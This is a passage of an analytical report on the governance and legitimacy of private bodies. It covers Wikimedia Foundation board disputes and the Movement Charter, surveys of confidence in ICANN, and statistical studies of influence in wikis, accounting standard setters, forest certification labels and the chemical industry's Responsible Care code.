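In December 2015, the trustees voted 8 to 2 to remove James Heilman, a Canadian doctor whom volunteers had elected to the board that year. The board said it had lost trust in him. Heilman said he had been pressing for openness about the Knowledge Engine, a planned search system that the foundation had discussed with donors but barely with volunteers.

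Staff were already unhappy with the foundation's executive director, Lila Tretikov. In February 2016 the foundation published the agreement for a $250,000 grant towards the project, which showed that the plan was more ambitious than managers had admitted. Tretikov announced her resignation that month. In 2017 volunteers elected Heilman to the board again.

Volunteers got their trustee back, but the staff may have done more than the volunteers to bring about Tretikov's departure. The rule that had let the board dismiss a trustee elected by volunteers did not change.

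### Fram and the arbitration committee

On 10 June 2019 the foundation's safety team banned Fram, an English Wikipedia administrator, from that edition for a year and refused to publish the complaints or the evidence. The foundation had banned people before, but normally from all its projects and permanently. Volunteers had assumed that their own arbitration committee would handle rudeness or harassment between editors.

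One administrator unblocked Fram, and the foundation suspended that administrator's powers. A second administrator unblocked Fram again. About 20 administrators resigned in protest within a few weeks, and the arbitration committee wrote an open letter to the trustees.

In early July the trustees supported giving the case to the committee. The foundation gave the committee its file, with some details blacked out, and agreed not to impose more temporary or partial bans on English Wikipedia until it had consulted volunteers. In September the committee lifted the ban but decided not to restore Fram's administrator powers automatically. Fram then asked the community for them and did not get enough support.

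Many of the protesters seem to have cared more about who judged the case than about clearing Fram. The foundation had a reasonable argument for secrecy, since people who report harassment may suffer more of it if their names come out. The committee partly accepted this argument and kept the file private.

This was probably the volunteers' clearest victory over the foundation. They had an elected body ready to take the case, and administrators had shown they were prepared to stop work.

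### When administrators took over Croatian Wikipedia

Local control can also protect administrators who abuse their power. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators ran Croatian Wikipedia and used it to promote far-right versions of history. Articles played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime during the Second World War, and the group blocked editors who objected.

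Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill studied the takeover in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024). They compared the Croatian edition with the Serbian one, which was of similar size and age and faced similar threats but largely escaped. They interviewed editors of both editions and people who worked across Wikimedia's projects, and identified three conditions that together made capture possible:

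- Croatian Wikipedia was an attractive target for people who wanted to shape how the nation saw its past.
- In its early years it let few people into the positions that control other editors' powers.
- It relied on personal relationships more than on formal rules, so critics had few procedures to appeal to.

Two editions are a small sample, and the researchers knew which one had gone wrong when they started looking for reasons. Their explanation is still plausible, and it fits Michels's idea that small groups of leaders tend to hold on to control. A statistical study of hundreds of other wikis also fits that idea.

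Complaints about the Croatian-language Wikipedia had reached the wider movement by 2013, when Croatia's education minister told students not to rely on it. Outsiders did not act effectively until November 2020, when volunteers from many projects agreed to ban one of its leading administrators from all Wikimedia projects. Investigators also found that members of that administrator's group had used duplicate accounts, which could make their support look larger than it was. Other administrators lost their powers, and in 2021 the foundation published an outside expert's report on what had happened.

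The principle that each edition governs itself had helped English editors in the Fram case. But it does little for editors whose complaint is about the people who decide complaints locally, and it probably made outsiders slower to help Croatian editors.

### Two votes on enforcing a code of conduct

The trustees approved a Universal Code of Conduct for all projects in February 2021. It bans harassment and abuse of power, including by administrators. Volunteers had not voted on the code, and several arbitration committees asked for a say in how the foundation would enforce it.

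In March 2022 about 59 per cent of some 2,300 voters supported the proposed enforcement rules. This exceeded the required half, but the trustees asked for changes because many voters had raised the same objections. They disliked compulsory training, for example, and worried that people might not be able to see the accusations against them. After a committee revised the text, about 76 per cent of roughly 3,100 voters supported it in January 2023, and the trustees ratified it that March.

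The two groups of voters differed, so the rise doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Still, incumbents who win a vote rarely take the losing side's complaints seriously and then hold a second vote.

The rules provided for a coordinating committee, which can step in when a project fails to enforce the code. Such a committee could have helped Croatian editors ten years earlier. But Bri and colleagues reported that its first election, in 2024, filled only seven of 16 seats, one short of a quorum. The organisers had to hold another election.

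### The Movement Charter and its Global Council

The most ambitious attempt to share the foundation's power began with a strategy process that recommended a charter for the whole Wikimedia movement. A drafting committee started work in 2021 with 15 members. Volunteers elected seven, affiliates selected six and the foundation appointed two. When affiliates met in spring 2024, they voted overwhelmingly against the existing draft and asked for many changes. The committee finished its text that June.

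The final charter from the Wikimedia Movement (2024) describes a Global Council that would start with 25 members. Volunteers would elect 12, affiliates would select eight, the foundation would choose one, and the council would appoint the other four to add expertise and diversity. The members whom volunteers elected would therefore be one short of a majority. The council could later grow to 100 members. It would have four jobs:

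- setting a long-term strategy for the movement
- deciding which affiliates to recognise
- deciding who gets grants, and setting standards for sharing out money
- advising the foundation on technology

People disagreed about how much power the council would have. Smallbones and HaeB (2024), in *Wikimedia Movement Charter ratification vote underway*, thought that its steering board might have as much power as the trustees, or more. They also quoted a summary in which a network of Central and Eastern European affiliates said the steering board would manage the foundation's budget.

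The text itself was weaker, because the foundation "should align" its work with the council's strategy but the council could not make it do so. The foundation would keep the servers, the brand and the main fundraising, though a footnote gave a community-led body linked to the council a part in final decisions on technology priorities. The trustees would also have to agree to any later change in the council's responsibilities. The council would have gained real power by controlling grants, and less by taking part in technology decisions, but its strategy would have depended largely on goodwill.

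The charter needed support from the trustees, 55 per cent of individual voters and 55 per cent of affiliates. Voting ran from 25 June to 9 July 2024. These are the results from *Movement Charter/Ratification/Voting* (2024), a page on Meta-Wiki, the site where Wikimedia's projects coordinate. The percentages leave out neutral votes.

| Voters | Yes | No | Neutral | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,710 | 623 | 113 | 73.3% |
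| Affiliates | 93 | 18 | 18 | 83.8% |

The trustees voted against the charter on 8 July, so it failed.

### Why the trustees refused

Two trustees who had acted as liaisons to the drafting committee, Nataliia Tymkiv and Lorenzo Losa, recommended rejecting the charter. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Board liaisons reflections on final Movement charter draft* (2024), they argued that the council's costs were hard to predict, especially because it could enlarge itself. They also argued that nobody had shown it would make better decisions than existing bodies, or explained how to tell whether it had succeeded. They thought the charter paid too much attention to organised affiliates and too little to people who edit.

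They also asked whether volunteers would accept a council decision they disliked just because they had been able to vote in the council's elections. The same question applies to any governance body, including the foundation's board.

Tymkiv, who chaired the board, added in *Wikimedia Foundation Board resolution and vote on the proposed Movement Charter* (Tymkiv, 2024) that the foundation faced generative AI, new regulation and slower income growth. She preferred practical trials with deadlines. Another trustee, Victoria Doronina, called the charter an attempted power grab by affiliates and said the quorum for individual voters was only 2 per cent. The charter gives the figure as 4 per cent, and the electoral commission confirmed that enough people had voted.

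Some outsiders shared these doubts. Two editors of Portuguese Wikipedia thought affiliates would have a strong advantage in winning control of the council. Wikimedia Australia wanted the foundation to give up some of its power but abstained, because it found the model complex, hard to amend and vague about accountability. Wikimedia Deutschland supported the charter as "good enough for now, safe enough to try", because rejecting it would leave all the power with 12 trustees.

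The design had faults, but the trustees handled their refusal badly. The drafting committee had asked them not to reveal their position until everyone else had voted, but the liaisons published their recommendation four days before voting opened. Wikimedia Australia thought this had influenced the vote. The board then decided a day before the polls closed, so it could not have taken the size of the majority into account, and it announced its decision a week before the results came out.

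The trustees ratified the conduct rules, which had won 76 per cent support, but rejected the charter, which won 73 per cent. A likely explanation is that the charter would have created a second body with a claim to speak for the movement, and the trustees stood to lose authority. Low turnout can't explain the difference, because fewer than 700 more people had voted on the conduct rules.

Volunteers did not resign in numbers comparable to the Fram case, and that autumn Losa and Doronina both won seats on the board again, according to the preliminary results in *One election's end, another election's beginning* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024). Most of the people who voted for the charter apparently didn't care about it enough to stop editing, or perhaps agreed that it needed more work. Volunteers also had representatives on the board, but Mike Peel, who held one of the community's seats, was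 the only trustee to oppose the refusal.

### Pilots in place of a council

The trustees approved three trials, covering technology, grants and support for affiliates. The technology trial produced the Product and Technology Advisory Council in October 2024. The foundation interviewed 22 of the 63 applicants and chose eight volunteers, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Product and Technology Advisory Council* (2024). The council's members were to decide together after a year whether to continue, and it still existed in July 2026.

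A Global Resource Distribution Committee began work on grants in August 2025. Its *GRDC Workshop* (2026) describes how it published a draft strategy on 17 July 2026 and took it to volunteers at their annual conference in Paris. The committee's main task so far has been to "design and propose" a way of distributing money. According to Wikimedia, the third trial, on the role of affiliates, had also moved on to planning its next steps.

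Before it dissolved in August 2024, the Movement Charter Drafting Committee (2024) welcomed the idea of trials but objected that the foundation alone would judge whether they worked. It also noted that none of the trials covered strategy for the whole movement, which was the council's first job.

Mahoney and Thelen would call these pilots layering. They have given some volunteers better access to the foundation's plans, but the board has kept its seats and its veto. The grants committee could amount to a real restructuring if the trustees let it make final decisions about money.

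### Who may stand for the board

The next dispute was over the board elections. In 2025, 12 eligible candidates stood for two community seats, and affiliates cut the list to six. In August the foundation postponed the vote to run background checks before the election instead of afterwards, and on 1 October the board adopted a new review process. Two days later, and five days before voting began, it announced a ballot with four names. It did not publicly name the two missing candidates or explain their removal.

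They were Lane Rasberry, who had reported on elections for the Signpost for years, and Ravan Al-Taie, an Iraqi editor. Rasberry said the board had told him that he lacked experience making decisions with other volunteers. A former trustee found this baffling, given Rasberry's 15 years of editing. The Jerusalem Post had accused Al-Taie of denying that Hamas used rape in its October 2023 attack. She said the article distorted her words and mistranslated her Arabic.

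Checking candidates early was sensible because, as The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025) pointed out, the board might otherwise have had to overrule an election result. But the board adopted the new process after it knew who the candidates were, and the criteria included reputational risk and judgement, which leave trustees a lot of discretion.

More than 200 people and 20 Wikimedia organisations signed petitions supporting one or both candidates, and many signatories promised to boycott the vote. Turnout was still roughly level with earlier years, according to Kolbe and colleagues. Heilman proposed that an independent group of elected volunteers, with access to confidential information, should decide who could stand. Wikimedia Deutschland suggested that the foundation stop using the word "election", since the board was choosing its own members.

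Doronina had meanwhile explained on a public mailing list why she could not support either candidate. Al-Taie complained to the new conduct committee. The first four members to vote all wanted to decline the case. The Signpost (2025) reported that Doronina apologised and suspended her work on the board in November.

In July 2026 the trustees proposed stricter rules for future candidates. *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) includes the full text. Candidates would need at least two years' experience, within the previous six, in a listed senior position, such as a seat on an arbitration committee, a large affiliate's board, one of several Wikimedia committees or the foundation's own board. The rules would also exclude any former trustee whom the board had removed "for cause", which might have kept Heilman off the ballot in 2017.

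The board asked for comments and expected to refine the proposal. Trustees oversee a large budget and a staff of hundreds, so there is a case for wanting people with experience. But the trustees would be limiting who could replace them. The proposal would exclude an administrator with 20 years of editing and no other office but accept someone who had advised one of the board's own committees for two years.

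## Surveys and experiments on whether people accept these bodies

Wikimedia's volunteers voted on the conduct rules and the Movement Charter, so we know how many voters supported each redesign. Most private governance bodies never hold such votes, so researchers have to survey people instead. In the most thorough of these surveys, ICANN's regular participants reported moderate to high confidence in the organization two to three years after its 2016 reform. The researchers surveyed them only once, so the results can't show whether the reform raised that confidence.

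### Ways to measure a belief

*Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to measure legitimacy. Researchers can pick a standard, such as fair representation, and ask people whether a body meets it. They can ask whether people have confidence in the body, or whether they would obey it when they disagree with it. They can also combine the three.

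Some of these questions could mislead someone studying a redesign. A forest owner might agree that the FSC's three chambers are fair and still think outsiders have no right to tell owners what to do. A registrar might say it would obey any decision ICANN makes, but only because it depends on ICANN.

Dellmuth and colleagues chose the question about confidence because it doesn't assume any particular cause of legitimacy, so researchers can use it to test whether legitimacy is associated with fairness, good results or something else. They also think the question captures what the political scientist David Easton called diffuse support, the goodwill that survives decisions people dislike.

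That last point is less certain because the ICANN survey asked about confidence in ICANN's "current workings". An engineer who thinks ICANN runs the root zone well but had no right to abolish the users' seats could still answer "high".

### Confidence among ICANN's participants

Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, report interviews with 467 ICANN participants, held from October 2018 to July 2019. Participants qualified if they had attended at least three of the nine main meetings between October 2015 and June 2018. The researchers invited all 30 people who had served on the board in that period, 182 staff, and a random sample of 741 people from the "community", ICANN's name for the companies, engineers, officials, campaigners and users who work on its policies. They also interviewed 62 "informed outsiders", who worked on internet governance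 elsewhere.

Interviewees rated their confidence from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). The last column of the table comes from the researchers' slides in *ICANN Legitimacy* (Jongen and Scholte, 2019).

| Group | Interviewed | Response rate | Average confidence | "High" or "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 30 | 100% | 3.00 | 73% |
| Staff | 132 | 72.5% | 3.11 | 79% |
| Community | 305 | 41.2% | 2.45 | 47% |
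| Informed outsiders | 62 | 34.4% | 2.18 | 30% |

Confidence was highest among the people who ran ICANN or worked for it. Within the community, it hardly varied between groups with very different amounts of power. It averaged 2.45 among domain name companies, 2.39 among civil society groups and 2.58 among governments, which have only an advisory role on policy. These averages should have been further apart if acceptance closely followed seats and votes.

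### What went with confidence

The interviews combined ratings with open questions so people could explain their scores. *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022) uses both to look for sources of confidence. Its main statistical model covers the 348 participants with complete answers and estimates how each factor relates to confidence when the others are held constant.

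The model's estimates are odds ratios, so an estimate of 2 means that the odds of a higher confidence rating double. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean for someone who otherwise had an even chance of giving a higher rating.

| Factor | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One step more satisfied with ICANN's accountability | 3.56 | 78% |
| One step more satisfied with its work on technical stability | 1.79 | 64% |
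| One step more personal benefit from ICANN | 1.22 | 55% |
| Board member instead of community member | 2.65 | 73% |
| Staff member instead of community member | 1.94 | 66% |
| Sees one step more inequality between rich and poor regions | 0.63 | 39% |

Confidence in ICANN was more strongly linked to accountability, an aspect of procedure, than to technical stability, an aspect of performance. This should encourage the designers of the 2016 reform, who put most of their effort into holding the board to account. But the effect may run the other way, since people who already trust ICANN will probably judge its accountability more favorably.

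Of ICANN's purposes, participants thought carrying out technical functions was more appropriate (3.46 out of 4) than promoting the global spread of the internet (2.86). A later article, *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2023), examined purpose, procedure and performance together. Many of the features it covered were associated with confidence in ICANN, but some were not, and personal and social circumstances also mattered.

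Representation was less closely linked to confidence in ICANN than one might expect at a multi-stakeholder body. Most participants thought that fluent English speakers and people from richer regions had more influence, and many also saw smaller inequalities of race, age and gender. On average, they found the language and regional inequalities moderately problematic, but only the regional inequality was associated with lower confidence. Women, younger people and participants from poorer regions were no less confident in ICANN than others once the model controlled for other factors.

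The open answers are consistent with the statistics. Before raising the subject of inequality, the interviewers asked people to explain their confidence in ICANN, and only 20 of the 467 mentioned any of these five inequalities.

Jongen and Scholte concluded that insiders may sincerely favour equality but are unlikely to insist on it. Incumbents can therefore leave the distribution of influence alone without losing much confidence among the people who attend. Critics have applied Gramsci's ideas about consent to the FSC, and a follower of Gramsci would say that ICANN had won these participants over by including them. The survey can't rule that out, but the participants may simply care most about whether the internet works.

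Participants valued inclusion in principle, rating the importance of letting every stakeholder take part at 3.67 out of 4, slightly below transparency (3.86) and expertise (3.81). They rated ICANN's actual practice on a scale from 1 to 5, giving it 3.82 for opportunities to take part but only 2.69 for timely decision-making. More consultation might well lower the score for timeliness.

### The people who stopped coming

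A sample of people who attended at least three meetings leaves out anyone who gave up after one or two, those who could never afford to travel, and most of the people who voted in 2000. Jongen and Scholte acknowledged the problem. Several interviewees told them that people without good English don't turn up, and one woman had stopped taking part after experiencing sexual intimidation.

The sample shows how unevenly different groups attended. A quarter of the participants, 120 people, were white men over 40 from richer regions with advanced English. Only five were women of colour aged 40 or under from poorer regions without advanced English.

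Comparing ICANN with the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion forum, suggests how much this sorting matters. ICANN's participants gave ICANN 2.54 and the forum 2.02. The informed outsiders, whom the researchers had found among the forum's regulars, gave the forum 2.52 and ICANN 2.18. Each group preferred the body whose meetings it attended. Taking part may have increased people's confidence, or the unconvinced may have stayed away. Either way, a survey of a body's regulars will probably overstate how widely it is accepted.

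### Elites and citizens

Between 2017 and 2019, a Swedish-led research programme surveyed 860 leaders in politics, government, business, research, the media and civil society. Some worked internationally, and the rest came from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. The programme also asked ordinary citizens parallel questions through the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of public attitudes.

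Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues (2021), in *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy*, compared elites' and citizens' confidence in international organizations in the five countries with data for both groups, using a scale from 0 (no confidence at all) to 3 (a great deal).

| Country | Citizens surveyed | Elites surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1,762 | 124 |
| Germany | 1,528 | 123 |
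| Philippines | 1,200 | 122 |
| Russia | 1,810 | 108 |
| United States | 2,596 | 122 |

Elites had more confidence in international organisations than citizens did, averaging 1.8 against 1.4. The gap was widest in Brazil, at 0.6, while in the Philippines citizens had slightly more confidence than elites. Among elites, officials differed most from the public and civil society leaders least. The citizen samples were nationally representative, but the researchers chose elites by quota, so the true gap may be larger or smaller than these figures.

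The gap was just as large for national governments, which suggests that much of it has little to do with how international organisations are designed. People's trust in their own country's institutions helped explain the gap almost everywhere. Confidence in a private body such as ICANN may likewise depend partly on how much people trust institutions in general, which redesigning its board will not change.

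The citizens' survey asked only about six intergovernmental organisations, including the United Nations and the World Trade Organization. Only the elite survey included private and mixed bodies. According to Dellmuth and colleagues, elites in the same five countries gave ICANN 1.73 and the FSC 1.66, close to the 1.67 they gave their national governments. They gave 1.40 to the Kimberley Process, which certifies that diamonds have not financed rebel wars, and 0.81 to FIFA, the scandal-ridden governing body of world football.

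Almost half of these elites gave no rating for ICANN or the FSC, and 59 per cent gave none for the Kimberley Process. For each of the six intergovernmental organisations, at most 7.4 per cent gave no rating. Jongen and Scholte decided not to survey the general public because, if so many national leaders have no opinion of ICANN, most of the public's answers would be guesses.

Elites outside ICANN were also much less enthusiastic about it in some of the regions where its participants liked it most. Filipino and South African elites gave it 1.27 and 1.29 out of 3, while participants from East, Southeast and South Asia gave it 2.83 out of 4 and those from sub-Saharan Africa 2.72. The comparison is rough because the scales and answer labels differ, but the contrast is large. Jongen and Scholte suggested that ICANN's efforts to support participants from these regions might have worked. Those efforts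 would not have reached elites outside ICANN.

### What experiments add

The ICANN survey could not establish whether good procedure causes confidence or confidence makes people think well of the procedure. Experiments can help answer this question. Researchers randomly assign people to groups that receive different information about an institution, so any difference in the groups' answers beyond random variation comes from the information.

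In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Scholte, Dellmuth and Tallberg report an experiment in four countries on whether people see the International Monetary Fund, the UN Security Council and the UN's climate convention as legitimate. Both procedure and performance affected people's views. People responded to how democratic, expert and fair an organisation was, and no single quality explained the results. More of these qualities mattered for economic governance than for security or climate.

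This is evidence against both the expectation of some reformers that better procedure will be enough and the view that people care only about results. A domain name system that fails would presumably lose support even if its board were well designed, and an accounting board with good standards could still lose support because of how it adopts them. However, the experiment tested organisations that belong to states, and people may want different things from a private body.

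Private bodies are harder to test because few people know them. In a study of public attitudes to private environmental governance, Neuner gave participants information about such organisations before asking for their views. This makes the answers more meaningful but less representative of the public, since most people have not read such information. The people whose acceptance a private body needs are also often specialists, such as timber buyers or auditors, who have money at stake and years of experience with the body.

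Researchers can sometimes randomise how a real decision is made, which reveals more than asking people to react to a description. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), the economist Benjamin Olken reported an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, which were randomly assigned to choose development projects either by direct vote or at meetings of representatives. Villagers who could vote directly were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute, although the two methods led to fairly similar projects.

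The villagers knew each other and the projects, so the result may not carry over to a global standard setter. But it shows that a vote can win acceptance even when it changes few decisions. This is useful both to people designing a fair process and to incumbents who want to hold a vote without risking much.

### What a before-and-after study would need

The ICANN survey took place after the 2016 reform, and there is no matching survey from before it, so the community's average of 2.45 could be a rise from, say, 2.0 or a fall from 3.0. The reform's effect is also hard to separate from other influences in those years, such as ICANN's spending on outreach.

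Repeating the survey would help only if researchers followed the same people. Suppose a body has 100 participants. Eighty rate their confidence in it at 2.5 and 20 critics rate it at 1, so the average is 2.2. If a redesign drives out all 20 critics, the average rises to 2.5 even though nobody changed their mind. Researchers would therefore have to interview the people who left and ask why they did.

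They would also need a comparison with a similar body that did not change. If confidence in ICANN had risen by 0.3 while confidence in the regional address registries rose by 0.2, the reform could plausibly account for only the remaining 0.1. This assumes that nothing else affected confidence in ICANN alone.

Survey questions should name the powers that a restructuring moved. Perhaps few of ICANN's participants were thinking of the Empowered Community when they rated ICANN's "current workings". In *Inequality in interest group involvement and the legitimacy of policymaking*, Rasmussen and Reher (2022) showed people in Britain, Germany and the United States pairs of invented decisions that varied which interests took part and whom the outcome favoured. Researchers could adapt this design to the FSC by varying the number of chambers and which side won a vote on logging, then asking FSC members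 which decision they would accept.

The FSC's next assembly would be a good time for such a study, especially if members debate an Indigenous chamber again. Researchers could interview members of all three chambers before the assembly, after it, and again after the next serious dispute, and the most useful answers would come from members on the losing side.

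## Statistical studies of who holds influence

A group's influence in a private governance body is how much it changes decisions from what they would have been without it. Surveys can show whether people accept the body, but not who has influence in it. Bylaws list each group's seats and votes, but these don't show how much influence it has. A campaign group could hold a third of a board's votes and still lose whenever a rule would cost companies money. A company with no seat could get a draft rewritten by phoning the person who writes it.

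Researchers look for indirect evidence of influence because they can't rerun a decision with one group left out. They count who can block others, ask firms which kinds of lobbying work, compare rules with the careers of the people who proposed them, and check whether members of a scheme behave differently from non-members. A group can get what it wanted without having influenced the decision. For example, firms that wrote in against a rule will look powerful if the board was going to drop it anyway.

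### Who runs a large wiki

In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested Michels's iron law of oligarchy on wikis, websites that volunteers write together. They analysed every edit made from 2004 to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that applied Wikipedia's model to other subjects.

If the iron law holds, then as a wiki gains contributors, it should appoint new administrators less often, and its existing administrators should do more of the administrative work. They should also undo more edits by experienced contributors. These contributors are rarely vandals, so undoing their edits is more likely to reflect a disagreement about what the wiki should be.

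On average, all three happened. A wiki with about 2.7 times as many registered contributors as an otherwise similar one had 0.81 times the odds of adding an administrator in a given week. If the smaller wiki had a 10 per cent chance, the larger one would have about 8 per cent. For each 1 per cent more registered contributors, Shaw and Hill estimated that administrators did 3 per cent more administrative editing and undid 5 per cent more contributions from experienced editors. The 3 per cent rate can't hold for long, because the model compares wikis with the same total amount of administrative editing, and administrators' share of that total can't exceed 100 per cent.

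The main weakness of these measures is that they also have innocent explanations. A wiki may appoint few new administrators because it has enough, and experienced editors make mistakes. Some wikis in the sample were also much more democratic than others, and Shaw and Hill left the reasons to later research.

The sociologist Piotr Konieczny had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009), which traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable facts developed and identified many factors that slowed or prevented oligarchy there. A study of one policy on one unusual wiki can't overturn an average across 683 wikis, but Wikipedia may be one of the exceptions. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, which Hill co-wrote, also suggests that growth alone can't explain capture, since the Croatian Wikipedia was captured while the similar-sized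 Serbian edition largely escaped. It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond wikis, and *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) still treated its application to open-source software projects as an open question.

### Which firms an accounting board hears

Accounting boards publish the letters they receive about draft rules, and researchers have used them to study lobbying since the 1970s. In 1978 Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman explained companies' positions on a proposed American standard by what each company stood to gain or lose. The letters show who wrote and what they wanted, but they are less reliable evidence of who changed the rule, because some companies get what they want before a draft appears and others expect to lose and don't write.

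For *Assessing the IASB*, Büthe and Mattli (2008) surveyed senior finance executives at 749 listed firms in the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom about the International Accounting Standards Board.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Never or rarely try to change a standard that may affect them | 61% | 62% |
| Try often, very often or always | 20% | 16% |
| When they don't try, believe their comments would have no effect | 77% | 89% |
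| Call comment letters effective | 93% | 51% |
| Call testimony at public hearings effective | 89% | 40% |
| Call direct contact with board members effective | 83% | 64% |
| Call asking a government ministry for help effective | 36% | 43% |

The last four rows cover only firms that had tried the method in question.

A board that counts letters is therefore hearing from a minority, even among large listed companies, and probably not a random one. More than 90 per cent of executives with an opinion thought that being a large firm mattered for influencing a standard, and half the European firms said commenting was too expensive. Nearly everyone thought early involvement was important, yet 22 per cent of American firms and 17 per cent of European ones usually heard about a standard only after the board had adopted it.

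European firms thought private contact worked better than letters. Of those that had spoken directly to the experts preparing early drafts, 77 per cent considered it effective. The firms rated access to this early stage of rule-making more highly than access to the later stage, which due process opens to everyone. Palfrey's study of ICANN's public forums had similar findings.

*The Politics of Setting Standards for Financial Reporting*, a chapter based on the same survey, concluded that American firms were considerably more successful than European ones at influencing international standards. Büthe and Mattli, summarising their explanation in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), argue that influence depends on how well a country's own institutions fit the international body. American firms had one national board, the FASB, which worked much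 like the IASB and could tell them early about coming changes and combine their views, whereas European firms had several national bodies. European firms had more influence over standards for manufactured products, because Europe had the better-organised system and American standard setting was fragmented.

Some of the survey's results fit this explanation badly. About 21 per cent of European firms usually heard of a new standard during the first drafting, compared with 13 per cent of American firms, and Europeans were more satisfied with how promptly they got information. If Americans had an advantage, it probably came from presenting a united position rather than from hearing sooner. The comparison is a little unfair because only 18 per cent of the American firms used the international standards, so many had little reason to keep track of them.

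The survey's main weakness is that it measures beliefs about influence. An executive who wrote a letter and then saw the draft change may give the letter too much credit. About a fifth of the firms that Büthe and Mattli approached took part, and the survey did not cover investors, who use the accounts these firms prepare.

### Members' careers and the rules they propose

Companies may not need to lobby a board whose members already think as they do. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, looked for this effect at the FASB. They collected the careers and political donations of all 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served between 1973 and 2007, and compared them with 149 draft standards.

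Allen and Ramanna rated each draft on relevance and reliability, which accountants often have to trade against each other. If a company bought a building for $1 million 20 years ago, the purchase price is reliable because anyone can check it, while an estimate of today's value is more relevant to an investor but easier to get wrong or manipulate. To avoid relying on their own judgement, they used 908 comment letters from the largest accounting firms. A computer program found the words "relevant" and "reliable" and their variants, and an assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study recorded whether the firm thought the draft would help or harm each quality.

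When more FASB members had worked in investment banking or investment management, the auditors tended to see its drafts as more relevant and less reliable. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of such members went with a rise in the relevance score equal to about 73 per cent of its average. This was partly because these boards proposed more use of fair value. Political affiliation also seemed to matter, but not once the model accounted for careers in finance.

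The Senate staff who wrote the Metcalf report had worried about members from the big accounting firms. Allen and Ramanna found no clear link between careers in auditing and the kind of rule proposed, but this finding is fragile because there were so few members. They reran the analysis 39 times, leaving out a different member each time. In some versions of the analysis, dropping either of two particular members made the expected link appear. The result for finance held in every rerun.

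The result for finance is still hard to interpret because the share of board members from finance rose from the mid-1990s, when fair value was also spreading, and something else could have caused both. Allen and Ramanna acknowledged that they couldn't separate members' own convictions from the politics of choosing them. As finance grew, it may have gained more say over who joined the board.

One way to avoid this problem is to compare members who faced the same draft. Jiang, Wang and Wangerin (2018), in *How does the FASB make decisions?*, read the dissents that individual members wrote. The reasons members gave were somewhat related to their professional backgrounds, but background could not fully explain their views on fair value, which also varied with the subject.

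In 2009 banks asked Congress for relief from the market-value rules that board members from finance had tended to favour, so the finance result also isn't evidence that banks captured the board. The financial industry had no single interest for those members to serve, because people who buy and sell investments want current prices, while a bank with bad loans may not.

### What two forest labels added to their rules

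Another approach is to compare the rules themselves with what different groups wanted. Scholars had disagreed for years about whether competition between the FSC and SFI was making forest standards stricter. In *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) argued that much of the disagreement came from people meaning different things by "strict". They separated three meanings, which the table illustrates with invented rules about streams.

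| Meaning | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the standard deal with the issue at all? | A company must have a policy on streams |
| Prescriptiveness | Does it say what the company has to do? | A company must leave a strip of trees along every stream |
| Performance level | How much does it demand? | The strip must be 30 metres wide, not ten |

A standard could cover every issue and still demand little more than written policies. To check for this, Judge-Lord and colleagues coded the American FSC standard and SFI's standard on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016.

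The FSC and SFI standards covered a similar range of issues throughout, and that range barely changed, although both began to address carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, the FSC's more so, which widened the gap. By 2016, for example, the FSC required companies to survey for vulnerable species or assume they were present, while SFI required a programme to protect threatened species at known sites. SFI asked for a written policy recognising Indigenous rights, whereas the FSC required free, prior and informed consent on both private and public land.

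Judge-Lord and colleagues could compare performance levels only issue by issue, because stream widths and workers' rights have no common unit. They noticed that the FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may even have benefited them.

This helps explain how SFI could tighten its rules, as Lawson and Cashore reported, and still face a complaint in Canada that the rules too often require only a programme. It also shows that a board can look balanced while its rules stay close to what the industry can comfortably accept. Companies might have influenced SFI's other directors, but they might not have needed to, because a scheme that depends on forest owners has reason to avoid rules that would make them leave.

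The study covers written requirements but not audits or enforcement, where both labels have faced much of their criticism. Its data begin the year after SFI separated from its trade association, so they can't show whether the separation changed the rules.

### Did a code without penalties change its members?

A body can divide its seats well and still have little influence over what its members do. In 1989 the trade association of American chemical makers created Responsible Care, a mandatory code for its members. The industry's reputation had been falling, especially after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The code listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed themselves, and the association had expelled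 none for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it was. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and type of product, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

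Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the association. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main model they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or plants, but few firms joined or left during the period, so this second test relied on few changes in membership. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, which the association could have presented as a success if nobody had compared members with non-members.

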